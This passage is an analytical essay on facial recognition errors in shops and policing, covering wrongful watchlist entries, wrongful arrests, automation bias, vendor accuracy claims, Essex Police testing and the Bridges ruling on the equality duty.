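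Some listings may be deliberate. In May 2026 the Guardian published an investigation in which a whistleblower, who had worked as a security guard at a shop using Facewatch, alleged that shops had put innocent people on watchlists for "malicious reasons". Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026) summarises the report and adds that 21 people wrongly flagged as criminals had contacted the group over the past year. One guard's account does not show how common malicious listings are. Facewatch's alerts exceeded 50,000 in April 2026 alone, according to Carroll's *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech* (2026). Dividing the 21 people by the number of alerts would not give an error rate, because most people whom a shop throws out will never contact a campaign group.

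The allegation is plausible, though, because a shop can add someone to the list without a police report or a conviction, and nobody tells the person. According to SmarterArticles' summary of a complaint that the law firm AWO drafted for Big Brother Watch in 2022, users could report incidents up to two years old, and the categories included "urban explorer" and "other". Facewatch's safeguards are the witness statement, its own review and the threat of suspension, but an employee with a grudge writes the statement and picks the footage for the review. That leaves suspension as the main deterrent, and it works only if the victim finds out and complains.

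A wrong listing also spreads through the shared watchlist. According to the same complaint, Facewatch sent entries to subscribing shops up to eight miles away in London and up to 46 miles away in very rural areas, though it has changed some of its practices since 2022.

Better software makes this worse for the person wrongly listed. At the 89% true positive identification rate in the Corsight test, a wrongly listed customer who visited every week would set off about 46 alerts a year, while an unlisted weekly shopper would set off an average of about one every 110 years. The wrongly listed customer would have as many false alerts as about 5,000 unlisted weekly shoppers combined. Raising the detection rate to 99% would increase that customer's alerts to 51 a year.

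Wrong listings matter more as false matches become rarer. In the earlier example, 100 days of scanning produced 178 correct matches and about 175 false ones. If 5% of the correct matches, or nine alerts, are to people who should never have been listed, those nine make up only about 5% of all the alerts about innocent people. If the vendor cuts false matches tenfold, the same nine make up a third, and at the Metropolitan Police's rate of one false alert in 300,000 faces they make up nearly three-quarters. At that rate, checking its list would be the most useful thing a shop could do for innocent customers.

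### When a lead becomes grounds for arrest

In November 2023 someone allegedly tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Police ran images of the suspect through a state-wide face search system operated by the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office. The system returned Dillon, a man from Fort Myers at the other end of the state, as a "93% match" (Minor, 2026, *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO*). Like the New Zealand supermarkets' 93%, that number is only a similarity score. Police arrested Dillon, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

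Dillon's case combines a false match with a mishandled alert. In his lawsuit, the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the warrant rested partly on the false match and partly on a photo line-up that the match had tainted. Biometric Update reported that the police dispute that face recognition was the only reason for the arrest, pointing out that two witnesses picked Dillon from a set of similar photographs. Jacksonville's sheriff, T. K. Waters, said of any officer who offered a face recognition hit as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest: "I would probably kick you out of my office".

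The line-up corroborates the match less than it seems to, because the software had searched a large database for the face most like the suspect's. An innocent man found this way would be the best likeness in the line-up, and even a witness with an excellent memory might well choose him. According to Tampa Bay 28's account of the complaint, one of the witnesses, a manager at the restaurant, recognised the suspect as a regular customer but had not seen the alleged incident. The complaint also alleges that investigators did not disclose Dillon's statement that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, or licence plate reader data that did not place him there. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, investigators had evidence that did not depend on Dillon's face and could have exposed the false match.

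Other cases in the area followed. Jalil Richardson, a father of ten from North Carolina, spent nearly three months in jail over a Jacksonville car theft that investigators later determined he had not committed (Action News Jax, *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his freedom*). Payne (2026) reported on another innocent man, "Nick", whose case cost him $45,000 (*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*). In October 2026, McConvey concluded that officers had treated search candidates as probable cause rather than as leads to investigate (*With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*).

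In the Baltimore County case, a student's bag of chips set off a gun alert, and police drew their guns even though safety staff had checked the alert and correctly cancelled it. The principal did not realise it had been cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support. Officers handcuffed the student before they found the chips. Omnilert said its process had worked as intended because it had passed a possible weapon to people for verification. But the district had two routes from an alert to the police, and the cancellation blocked only one.

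### How well people correct the software

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated result more weight than the evidence justifies, either by following it when other information contradicts it or by failing to notice what it missed. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated monitoring task a computer aid that was usually right. They missed events that the aid did not report, and followed its wrong advice even when other indicators, which were always correct, contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

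Comparing unfamiliar faces is hard even without such bias. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) asked people to look for a target among similar faces that an algorithm had picked from a passport database. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult targets. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, so practice alone had not helped. Highly trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better than both groups. The errors include missing a target who was there, so the error rate is not the rate at which staff approve false matches. But shop managers are closer to the passport officers than to the examiners, and usually have less time.

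The software's result adds to the difficulty. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), Fysh and Bindemann showed participants pairs of faces already labelled "same" or "different", and most of the labels were right. In all three experiments, participants were less accurate when the label was wrong.

In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked volunteers to rate how similar two faces were, either with no label or with a verdict that supposedly came from a computer or a person. The label shifted their ratings by a full step on the scale, and its supposed source made no difference. It did not make them worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, which suggests that they still looked carefully but needed less resemblance to accept a pair labelled as a match. A second employee who knows that a colleague has already approved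 a match may therefore add less protection than a shop expects, and the same problem could affect the two-person check in EU law.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had caused the tool to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and the family's records, whereas a shop employee has two pictures and an allegation. The study covered one agency with experienced staff, but the result fits the argument for giving reviewers evidence that the software did not use.

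### Testing the process as well as the model

A vendor can truthfully call its software accurate even when the shops that use it accuse innocent people. Facewatch's claim of 99.98% accuracy could be correct, but that accuracy would not have helped Long or Rajah. A deployer that wants to know how often it accuses innocent people has to test the whole process, from the incident report to the conversation at the door.

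A shop could find wrong listings by having someone other than the employee who filed the report check a random sample of entries against the full footage and the till records. That check would have cleared Long, and it requires no access to the vendor's model. The shop could measure how well staff review matches by mixing pairs of lookalikes into their ordinary alerts and counting how many they approve. The result would replace the guess in the earlier calculation that an employee approves half of the false alerts. To test whether staff approach the right person, the shop could put a volunteer on the list, send the volunteer into a busy shop and record whom the staff stop. A school could run a similar drill by cancelling a test alert and asking everyone who received it what they would do next.

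Vendors can reasonably object that such a test makes them responsible for staff they do not employ. Facewatch did not hire the managers at Sainsbury's and cannot make them look more carefully. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office takes this position in the Dillon case, although it is a public body that runs the system, not a software company. It says that face recognition results "are never matches", that it required proper use, and that only the officer who decided to make the arrest is liable, according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026). Holding the vendor liable for every mistake by shop staff could also weaken the shop's reason to train them.

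The objection is right about who should be responsible for a careless manager, but that is not a reason to drop the test. The deployer employs the manager, so it should run the test and answer for that part of the result. The vendor also affects what the manager does, because it controls the picture on the phone, the percentage beside it, how quickly the alert arrives and, at Facewatch, which reports are accepted onto the list. If staff at many shops keep approaching the wrong customer with the same alert screen, the vendor should change the screen, even though each shop could truthfully call its own case human error. A shop with one incident a year would struggle to see that pattern, while a vendor that collects outcomes from all its clients could see it within months.

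## What an accuracy test says about a system in use

Facewatch advertises its system as 99.98% accurate, but a shop cannot use that figure without knowing what it is a percentage of. The company sent more than 50,000 alerts in April 2026, according to Carroll. If 0.02% of alerts are wrong, about ten of those were for the wrong person. If instead 0.02% of all scanned faces trigger a false alert, there are 200 false alerts for every million visitors. A thousand shops with 10,000 visitors a week each would then receive almost 8,700 false alerts a month, about one in six of the alerts Facewatch sent.

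"Accuracy" can also mean the share of all decisions that are right, including decisions to raise no alert. That figure would be worthless. In the earlier example, two of every 10,000 passers-by were on the list. A system that never raised an alert would be right about the other 9,998, so it would be 99.98% accurate while missing both people on the list.

Biometric Update reported that Facewatch reaches its 99.98% figure with two algorithms and human review, so the company may be counting only the alerts that reviewers confirm. If two in 10,000 visitors are on the list and the system catches 89% of them, it must flag no more than one in 28 million unlisted visitors for 99.98% of its alerts to be correct. Corsight's software flagged one in 5,700 with a list of 18,000 images. Facewatch uses other software, but if its main algorithm did about as well, the second algorithm and the reviewers would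 have to reject all but one in 5,000 of its false alerts.

Facewatch's founder, Simon Gordon, once gave the accuracy as 99.85%, according to The Decoder. Biometric Update's *Facewatch FRT records twice as many UK retail alerts in 2025* reports that the company sent 516,739 alerts that year. If both percentages refer to alerts, about 775 of those would have been wrong at the older rate and about 103 at the newer one.

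The accuracy figure also depends on what the company counts as an error. If Facewatch leaves out the false accusations that it blames on human error, they will not lower its 99.98% figure, however many innocent customers shops throw out. A shop should therefore ask how many errors there were, out of how many alerts or visitors, how long the list was, and how anyone found out that an alert was wrong.

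### The FTC's cases against vendors

The FTC has acted against three American vendors over claims of this kind. Workado advertised its AI-writing detector as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that in independent testing the detector was 53% accurate on general-purpose writing, barely better than chance, because the model was suited only to academic text. A buyer who wanted to check blog posts would have learned little from even an honest test on academic papers.

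IntelliVision told buyers that its face recognition software had no racial or gender bias and was trained on millions of faces. According to the FTC, the training images came from only about 100,000 people, and the company lacked evidence for its claim about bias. Evolv sells scanners that screen people for weapons, including at school entrances. The FTC alleged that the scanners missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife later used to stab a student, and flagged harmless belongings.

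All three companies settled. Evolv's November 2024 settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. The FTC finalized its orders against IntelliVision in January 2025 and Workado in August 2025. The settlements forbid unsupported claims, but no court ruled on the allegations, so the cases do not establish how much testing a vendor needs before it can advertise a percentage.

### Technology, scenario and operational tests

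ISO/IEC 19795, the international standard for testing biometric systems, describes three kinds of test. One of these, the technology test, runs the software on stored images or video. Testers can run different vendors' algorithms on the same recordings, so they know that any difference in results comes from the software. The test does not show how the software performs with the deployer's own cameras, lighting and staff.

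In a scenario test, volunteers walk past a complete system in a setting that imitates real use. The testers decide who is on the watchlist and who walks past, so they know whom the system should flag. They also decide how the volunteers behave, but real customers may behave differently.

An operational test measures the system where the deployer uses it, on the people who happen to pass by. It includes everything the other tests leave out, but usually nobody knows how many listed people passed without an alert. Mistakes also have real consequences. The Metropolitan Police's ten trials between 2016 and 2019 looked for wanted people rather than volunteers. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’ with inadequate safeguards* reports that researchers questioned whether "trial" was the right word.

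Vendors often cite the large, public technology tests run by the US agency NIST. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* argues that such benchmarks are good for tracking progress in the field but a poor guide to how a system performs in real conditions. In its 2022 guidance, the College of Policing similarly calls NIST's results a good starting point and expects the system's owner to work out how they relate to the algorithm it actually runs, usually by measuring that algorithm on realistic data.

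### How Essex Police chose its threshold

Essex Police chose Corsight's software in 2024, when Britain had no agreed standard for testing live face recognition. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) explains that it was up to each force to ask its supplier for independent test results. Jennings is the detective superintendent who authorises the deployments.

Corsight pointed to a 2022 NIST test in which its algorithm mistook one person for another at rates ranging from 1 in 2,000 for white women to about 1 in 900 for Black women. The assessment presents the difference between these rates, 0.0006, as the smallest gap of any algorithm in the test. The rate for Black women was more than twice the rate for white women, but subtracting one from the other makes the gap look tiny. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, NIST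 held no information to support the accuracy figures that Corsight cited.

Even if the figures are right, they describe comparisons between two images, while a camera checks every face against the whole watchlist. With 2,000 people on the list, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per comparison would set off a false alert for about 86% of passers-by. The force therefore has to run the software at a much stricter setting than the one in the NIST figures, and the gap between groups may differ at that setting.

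An earlier version of the assessment said that the force would set the threshold "at 0.6 or above", because false alerts were equally common across groups at that level. Computer Weekly reported that the number came from the National Physical Laboratory's test of NeoFace, an algorithm made by NEC. Essex uses Corsight's software instead, and each vendor has its own scale, so 0.6 on one is unrelated to 0.6 on the other. In practice the force used 55 out of 100. The laboratory later judged Corsight's software equitable at both 55 and 60, so relying on the NeoFace number did no harm, but nobody at the force could have known that in 2024.

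Critics of face recognition also cite tests of one system as evidence about another. Carroll's article about Facewatch quotes false positive rates of 0.04% for white people and 5.5% for Black people. Those figures come from the laboratory's test of the Cognitec software that police use to search custody photographs, so they are not evidence of how Facewatch performs.

The force ran its own test before it started. Over two days in July 2024, police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups walked past the cameras. The software produced no false alerts at a threshold of 45, and the force concluded that 45 was safe. The National Physical Laboratory later estimated that, at this threshold and with a list of 1,800 images, the software would produce one false alert in 8,300 passes. At that rate, a test in which 50 officers each walked past 20 times would have almost a 90% chance of producing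 no false alerts. The force chose a stricter threshold of 55 for its deployments.

Jennings also lists a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how a company manages its AI work. The certificate gives no information about error rates. Jennings also writes that the algorithm "has passed" ISO/IEC 19795-1, but that standard sets out how to run and report a test and has no pass mark.

### Two results for the same software

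Two independent tests followed. In February 2025, Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge had 188 actors walk past the force's cameras in Chelmsford. This was mostly a scenario test, since the researchers knew who was on the list, but it used the real equipment in a real street. The National Physical Laboratory ran a technology test, using the same video to test Corsight's software as it had used for NEC's, recorded in London and Cardiff in 2022.

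| Evidence | People and place | Listed people found at 55 | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Physical Laboratory | 401 people, 3,988 passes, recorded video | 89% | 7, with 180,000 images on the list |
| Cambridge | 188 actors, 2,251 observations, Chelmsford | 50.7% | 6 in the whole test |
| The force's own record to February 2026 | 2,586,230 faces, 76 deployments | Unknown | 4 known |

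The force had recorded 350 positive alerts by February 2026. If all of them were correct, the system missed about 43 listed people at a detection rate of 89%, or about 340 at a rate of 50.7%.

The Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises the force, suggested bringing both teams together to work out why their results differed. The laboratory's favourable conditions probably explain some of the gap. Its watchlist photographs were sharp, evenly lit and taken on the same day as the video, while the force uses custody pictures that may be years old and photographs from the families of missing people. The laboratory also asked its volunteers to walk normally and not look down at their phones, though a wanted person who sees a police van may well do so.

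Weather and place matter too. The laboratory filmed on five bright, sunny summer days, and the share of listed people that the software found still varied from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. Cambridge tested in February, so the weather may explain some of the 38-point gap, but the nine-point range among the laboratory's summer days leaves most of it unexplained.

The cameras are a more likely explanation. The laboratory's recordings did not come from Essex's vans, and after the force stopped its deployments, Corsight changed how the system handled camera settings, for instance after a change to wide lenses. It also raised the minimum face size for recognition from 50 to 60 pixels. If the vans had been capturing small or blurred faces, the same algorithm would have had less facial detail to compare in Chelmsford than in the laboratory.

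Whatever the reason for the difference, Cambridge's result is the better estimate of how many listed people the force was finding in 2025, because it includes the force's cameras, though the laboratory's is better for comparing Corsight with NEC. Which result is used also affects where to set the threshold. The Police Chief Scientific Adviser had doubts about lowering it from 55 to 51 because the laboratory's video showed a gain of only 1.7% in identifications. If the software misses half of the listed people on the street, many of them may be scoring just below 55, and lowering the threshold could gain more than that. Cambridge recommended lowering it.

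The force had an earlier hint that it might be missing people. On 19 October 2024 the system produced five alerts in Southend, one of them false. Officers then replayed the footage with the threshold at 40 and got alerts for four more people, who appeared to match their watchlist photographs. If those matches were correct, the live system had identified four listed people and missed four, which is very close to Cambridge's result. But the four extra people may have been lookalikes, because at the laboratory's rates a threshold of 40 would produce about eight false alerts from the 39,401 faces scanned that day. Nobody stopped the four people, so their identities can't be confirmed.

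### Why the deployments stopped

Essex Police stopped its deployments on 26 August 2025. It told the public that it did so after receiving the Cambridge study. Jennings records a more immediate reason, three false alerts in nine days, though he also lists the pause among the responses to the study. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports that a company announcement attributed the pause to an ICO audit. The ICO did not carry out that audit until November.

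The force's account of its four false alerts is also doubtful. The force says on its website that poor-quality watchlist images, which the system now rejects, caused all of them. That explanation fits the October 2024 alert, caused by a thumbnail, and the 18 August 2025 alert, where the image was only 1.9 kilobytes. But Jennings describes the image behind the 23 August alert as reasonable quality, and the image behind the last alert was more than twice the recommended size. That image showed a missing child from the side, and the match scored 75, far above the threshold. A minimum image size would probably not have prevented that alert.

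The force resumed using the system in April 2026 with new settings, and Corsight says it has also changed the algorithm to reduce the differences between groups, so neither the 89% nor the 50.7% figure necessarily describes the system Essex now uses.

### Differences between groups

The two tests' measurements of bias were closer than their public conclusions suggest. Cambridge found that the system recognised Black people significantly more often than others, while the laboratory found no significant difference. By Cambridge's measurements, the system would recognise about ten more Black people than white people out of 100 listed people from each group. The Daily Perspective's *Algorithm Bias Halts Essex Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) reported that Black people were 27% more likely than others to be recognised. That figure sounds larger because it is a relative difference and the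 system recognised only about half of all listed people. In the laboratory's test, the software recognised 94% of passes by listed Black men and 86% of passes by listed white men.

The laboratory tested all six combinations of sex and ethnicity together and found that chance could explain the variation. Taken alone, the gap between Black and white men is about three times its standard error, which would ordinarily count as significant, but this overstates the evidence because the most extreme pair among six groups will often show a large gap by chance. The laboratory also notes that more Black volunteers came on the day when the software worked best. A "not significant" result means only that the test could not rule out chance, so it does not establish that the software treats the groups alike, which the force's description of the threshold as "equitable" might suggest.

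A higher detection rate for Black people does not harm people who are not on the list. But it means that a Black offender is more likely to be caught than a white one, and Bland told Wilding and Booth that this deserved further investigation.

Jennings summarises Cambridge as finding no disparity in incorrect identifications. But four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, an imbalance the Cambridge report called "suggestive rather than conclusive", according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. If the errors were independent, an imbalance at least that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Six errors are too few to establish whether there is a disparity, but the force should not have reported them as showing none.

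### What zero errors can prove

Suppose a system has a false positive rate of p and n unlisted people walk past it. The chance that it raises no false alert is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n passes without a false alert, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n.

A tester needs about 171,000 passes without a false alert to support a claim that the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is below 1 in 57,000, and more than a million in total to support it separately for each of the laboratory's six groups. Even the smaller test is hard to pass, because a system whose true rate was exactly 1 in 57,000 would average three false alerts. A system would need a true rate of about 1 in 766,000 to have an 80% chance of recording none.

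The same rule applies to alerts. If Facewatch means that 99.98% of its alerts are correct, someone would have to verify the person's identity in 15,000 consecutive alerts without finding an error to support that figure. A shop that presses "no match" when a face looks wrong has not verified the person's identity in the alerts it accepts.

The National Physical Laboratory estimated a false alert rate of 1 in 57,000 from only 3,988 passes. It tested with a list a hundred times as long and scaled the result down to a list of 1,800, so its seven false alerts count as seven in 398,800 passes. This is a sensible way to get more from a small test, but seven events leave a wide margin of error. If they were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 30,000. Five of the seven came from one woman, so they were not independent and the uncertainty is greater.

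A longer list does not add new passers-by to the test. If one person in 1,000 has a face that the software keeps confusing with others, a test with 401 volunteers has a two in three chance of including no such person. Even 171,000 passes by the same few hundred people would not solve this, because repeat passes add no new faces.

Zero false alerts for one group can be just as uninformative. White volunteers made roughly 1,680 passes and set off no false alerts at the threshold of 55. By the 3/n rule, their false alert rate with the 180,000-image list could still be as high as 0.18%, slightly above the average for everyone in the test. A high score also does not guarantee a correct match. None of the laboratory's false alerts scored above 61, but the force's false match with the missing child scored 75.

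### One false match in 383,356 attempts

In early 2025 the force reported one false match in 383,356 "match attempts" over 38 deployments, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*. That is an accuracy of 99.9997%. With one error instead of none, the upper 95% limit is about 4.7/n. If the attempts were separate passes by unlisted people and the force noticed every false match, the record would support an FPIR below 1 in 81,000, which is better than the laboratory's estimate.

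There may be more attempts than passes, because software can log the same person again when they step out from behind someone or appear on a second camera. The laboratory had to merge such duplicates before counting. If each passer-by produced four attempts, the force had fewer than 96,000 passes, and its record supports only the claim that the rate is below about 1 in 20,000.

The force's later totals make the counting harder to trust. For the same 76 deployments and four false alerts, Jennings gives 2,586,230 faces, while the Essex Police website gives "more than 108,000". Jennings's total would mean one false alert in about 647,000 faces, and the website's would mean one in 27,000. The website's total contradicts the force's promise, on the same site, of fewer than one false alert in 57,000 faces. The larger total is also odd, because it implies an average of about 58,000 faces for each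 deployment after the first 38, but none of the 16 deployments since the restart that the website lists reached 33,000.

The force may also have missed some false matches. The absence of recorded false matches in those 16 deployments would support a rate below 1 in 94,000. But if all 27 alerts that led to no intervention were wrong, which is unlikely, the rate would be about 1 in 10,000. To narrow that range, the force would have to record how it established that each of the 27 was correct.

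Even a perfect count could not show whether false alerts fall equally on different groups, because the system deletes the faces of people who set off no alert, and nobody knows how many of them were Black or white. The 99.9997% figure also excludes the listed people whom the cameras missed.

Detection is much easier to test than the false positive rate. A shop could put 100 volunteers on its watchlist and have each of them walk in once. The measured detection rate would be accurate to within about ten percentage points, enough to tell 89% from 51%. If 100 unlisted volunteers walked in and set off no alerts, the shop would know only that its false positive rate was probably below 3%. With 10,000 visitors a week, that could still mean up to 300 false alerts a week.

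## The duty to make enquiries when the vendor keeps its data secret

A deployer that learns little from its own deployments may ask the vendor how it built the model, but the vendor may refuse. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) is the leading English decision on what a police force must do in that case.

South Wales Police led the national trials of live face recognition. The force licensed NEC's NeoFace Watch software and used it about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, at various large public events. The cameras may have scanned around 500,000 faces, which the software compared with watchlists of 400 to 800 people. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who lives in Cardiff, said the cameras had captured him twice, in a shopping street just before Christmas 2017 and at a defence exhibition the following March.

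Bridges won on three points. The force had no clear criteria for whom to list or where to put the cameras, so its use of the system was not "in accordance with the law", as the right to private life requires. This also made its data protection assessment defective. The third point, which concerns testing, was that the force had breached the public sector equality duty.

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires a public authority to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The duty goes back to the 1999 inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, which found institutional racism in the police. Parliament wanted public bodies to look for unequal effects before anyone proved them. So Bridges argued that the force had never found out whether NeoFace was biased, without alleging that it was.

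### What the witnesses knew

Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, gave expert evidence for Bridges. He explained that software trained on an unbalanced set of faces can have a high error rate for particular groups. To check for this, the force would need to know at least how many men and women, and how many people of different races, were in the training set. Neither the force nor Jain knew this, and Jain accepted that he could not say whether this system discriminated.

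The force relied on Paul Roberts, who ran the face recognition business of an NEC subsidiary. He said the training set had roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but that its exact make-up, scale and sources were commercially sensitive. Jain replied that this was not enough to rule out bias.

Jain was right, but even the full list of training faces would not have shown whether the system was less accurate for some groups than others. A model trained on equal numbers of men and women can still misidentify women more often, for instance because their photographs were worse. The only way to find out is to measure its errors on each group.

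A police constable, Dominic Edgell, had tried to check for bias using the force's own records. He reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false, and saw no bias. About 98% of the people correctly flagged and 98.5% of those wrongly flagged were "white north European". The court replied that he did not know who had walked past without setting off an alert, because the system had deleted their facial data.

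In his figures, about three of the 208 false alerts were for people outside the "white north European" group. If such people made up 1.5% of the crowd, their false alert rate was the same as everyone else's, but if they made up 0.5%, it was three times as high. Minorities probably make up more than 1.5% of Cardiff crowds, which would point to a lower rate for them, but nobody had counted how many were there.

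Edgell also reported virtually no difference between the sexes, although 82% of the alerts for women were false, compared with 66% for men. That gap doesn't prove bias, because fewer listed women than listed men may have walked past.

### The court's reasoning

The lower court had found "an air of unreality" in the complaint, since nothing suggested that this particular software was biased. The Court of Appeal thought that this put the cart before the horse, because the duty exists to stop a public authority from overlooking information it ought to consider. Its argument has four premises:

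1. The equality duty belongs to the public authority that uses the software.
2. The authority cannot delegate it.
3. If the authority lacks relevant information, it must take reasonable steps to get it.
4. A vendor's commercial secrecy may be understandable, but it does not discharge the authority's duty.

South Wales Police had never checked NeoFace for bias, directly or through independent verification. It obtained Roberts's statement only because Bridges had sued. It was therefore in breach whether or not the software was biased.

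The force also said in its defence that officers reviewed every match before acting. The Court of Appeal answered that people also misidentify others, and that checking matches does not show whether the software is biased. The lower court had also given the force credit for reviewing its results during the trial, but the Court of Appeal held that the duty applies equally to trials, where gathering information matters even more.

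### How well the premises hold up

The Act places the duty on "a public authority", so it is fairly clear who owes it. The ban on delegation cannot mean that every force must employ its own statisticians, because the court accepted independent verification as one way to comply. A force may pay somebody else to run the test, but it must still read the results, ask whether the test resembles its own use of the system, and decide what to do about any gap.

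The duty to seek missing information is the most open to dispute of the four, because a force could always ask one more question. The court limited the duty to reasonable steps and said that it "does not require the impossible". It also relied on Jain's evidence that other face recognition programs had shown bias, which gave the force a reason to enquire about this one. The better reading is that an agency should also enquire where a biased system could do serious harm, even if nobody has found bias in similar systems. Otherwise, a benefit agency that buys a new kind of fraud score might argue that it had no reason to enquire, when nobody had looked for bias in such scores. Accepting that argument would reward the ignorance that the court criticised.

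The ruling on secrecy is right, but the court was not quite accurate in writing that the manufacturer would not divulge the details "so that it could be tested", which implies that secrecy made testing impossible. A force can run photographs of known people through the software and count the errors for each group without seeing the training data. Such tests have limits, but they were a reasonable step that NEC's secrecy did not prevent. If NEC's licence had also forbidden testing, the force could have made permission to test a condition of buying.

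### How much enquiry is enough

The court said that a force should satisfy itself that the software does not have an "unacceptable bias", and it hoped that all forces would do everything reasonable to make sure of that. It set no minimum number of volunteers and no maximum gap between groups.

An outside test is the obvious way to comply. The National Physical Laboratory tested NeoFace in 2023 for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a later test. South Wales Police therefore got its independent evidence more than two years after losing in court. The High Court judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) records that, at a threshold of 0.6, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 1 in 6,000 for a watchlist of 10,000 and 1 in 60,000 for a watchlist of 1,000.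 A Metropolitan Police witness said that the laboratory had found no statistically significant differences by sex or race.

That is far more than South Wales Police had in 2020, and it would probably have met the duty. But the High Court did not decide the point. The claimants had not raised the equality duty, nobody challenged the laboratory's findings, and the lawyers did not refer the judges to the text of its report.

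A force cannot rely on one test indefinitely, because the equality duty is continuing. Roberts told the court that NEC typically releases a new version of the algorithm every year. The Metropolitan Police raised its threshold to 0.64 in July 2024. A new version or a new threshold could widen or narrow the difference between groups.

The duty concerns process rather than results. A force could test its software properly, find that it makes more mistakes with Black faces, give that serious thought and keep using it without breaching the duty. A court would not substitute its own view of how much weight the finding deserved. This is a weakness for anyone who wants the law to prevent biased searches. The remedy may also be limited, as in *Bridges*, where it was only a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully.

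The court defended a process duty on the grounds that good processes tend to produce better decisions and make public bodies accountable. Testing can also help a person whom the software misidentified. If the force has measured a gap, that person can use the result as evidence for a claim under the separate rules that forbid discrimination itself, where they may otherwise have none.

### Why shops escape the duty

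Section 149 of the Equality Act covers public authorities and private bodies that exercise public functions. A supermarket protecting its own stock is unlikely to count as either. The Act also forbids shops to discriminate against customers, but a customer who sues on that ground, unlike Bridges, needs evidence of unequal treatment, and the shop and the vendor hold most of it.

Data protection law applies to shops. The ICO (2025) says that any use of personal data, including biometric data, must be lawful, fair and proportionate. Under the UK GDPR, a shop that plans high-risk processing must first assess the risks to people and set out how it will deal with them. It must also be able to show that it complies. A shop that just copies the vendor's claim of "no bias" into its assessment has not assessed that risk, so the ICO could reach much the same result as in *Bridges* by asking for the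 evidence.

The law does not prescribe a particular bias test, but someone has to ask for the evidence. In 2021 the ICO looked at a group of organisations using live face recognition in public places and found that none fully complied with data protection law, as Local Government Lawyer reported.

### The Information Commissioner's audits

The ICO had intervened on Bridges's side, according to Computer Weekly. Its first audit of police face recognition covered South Wales Police and Gwent Police. According to 5 Essex's *The Data Brief*, a barristers' bulletin, the ICO found in August 2025 that both forces complied with data protection law, and it praised their impact assessments and their quick deletion of faces that did not match. It wanted better documentation and training. The ICO (2025) cautioned that the result was not an approval for other forces.

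Audits of Essex and Leicestershire followed. In March 2026 the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) advised all forces to test routinely for bias from the technology's design, the training data or the makeup of the watchlist. By then Essex had paused its deployments and obtained two independent tests.

The advice goes further than *Bridges*, which was about the software, by including the watchlist. A force could use an unbiased model and still flag innocent Black people more often if Black people are over-represented on the list, because a Black passer-by would have more potential lookalikes there than a white one. Testing the vendor's model with a balanced list would not reveal this.

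The advice does not specify how often a force should test or how many people each test should include. It is also hard to follow, because the prompt deletion that the ICO praised removes the records a force would need to compare error rates between groups. South Wales Police had the same problem in 2020. In practice, forces have to stage tests with volunteers or buy tests on recorded video.

By August 2026 the ICO had audited five police forces. Its deputy commissioner said the audits had revealed "inconsistencies in data protection compliance", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

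### Bias in the Police National Database search

The largest failure to make enquiries involved still photographs. British police added face search to the Police National Database in 2013 and now run about 25,000 searches a month, using Cognitec's algorithm. The Home Office, with police and scientific advisers, commissioned an independent test in winter 2023, about a decade after forces began searching faces and three years after *Bridges*. No court has ruled on whether the forces breached the duty, but under the reasoning in *Bridges* they would have struggled to explain the delay.

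On 4 December 2025 the Home Office published the results. If the person in the image was in the database, the search returned the right face more than 99% of the time. Quinn reported that the FPIR, the share of searches for people not in the database that returned at least one wrong face, was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people.

As in Dillon's case in Florida, the person most at risk is whoever in the database looks most like the suspect.

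The Home Office said the problem arose "in a limited set of circumstances". The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC) said more bluntly that forces had used the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

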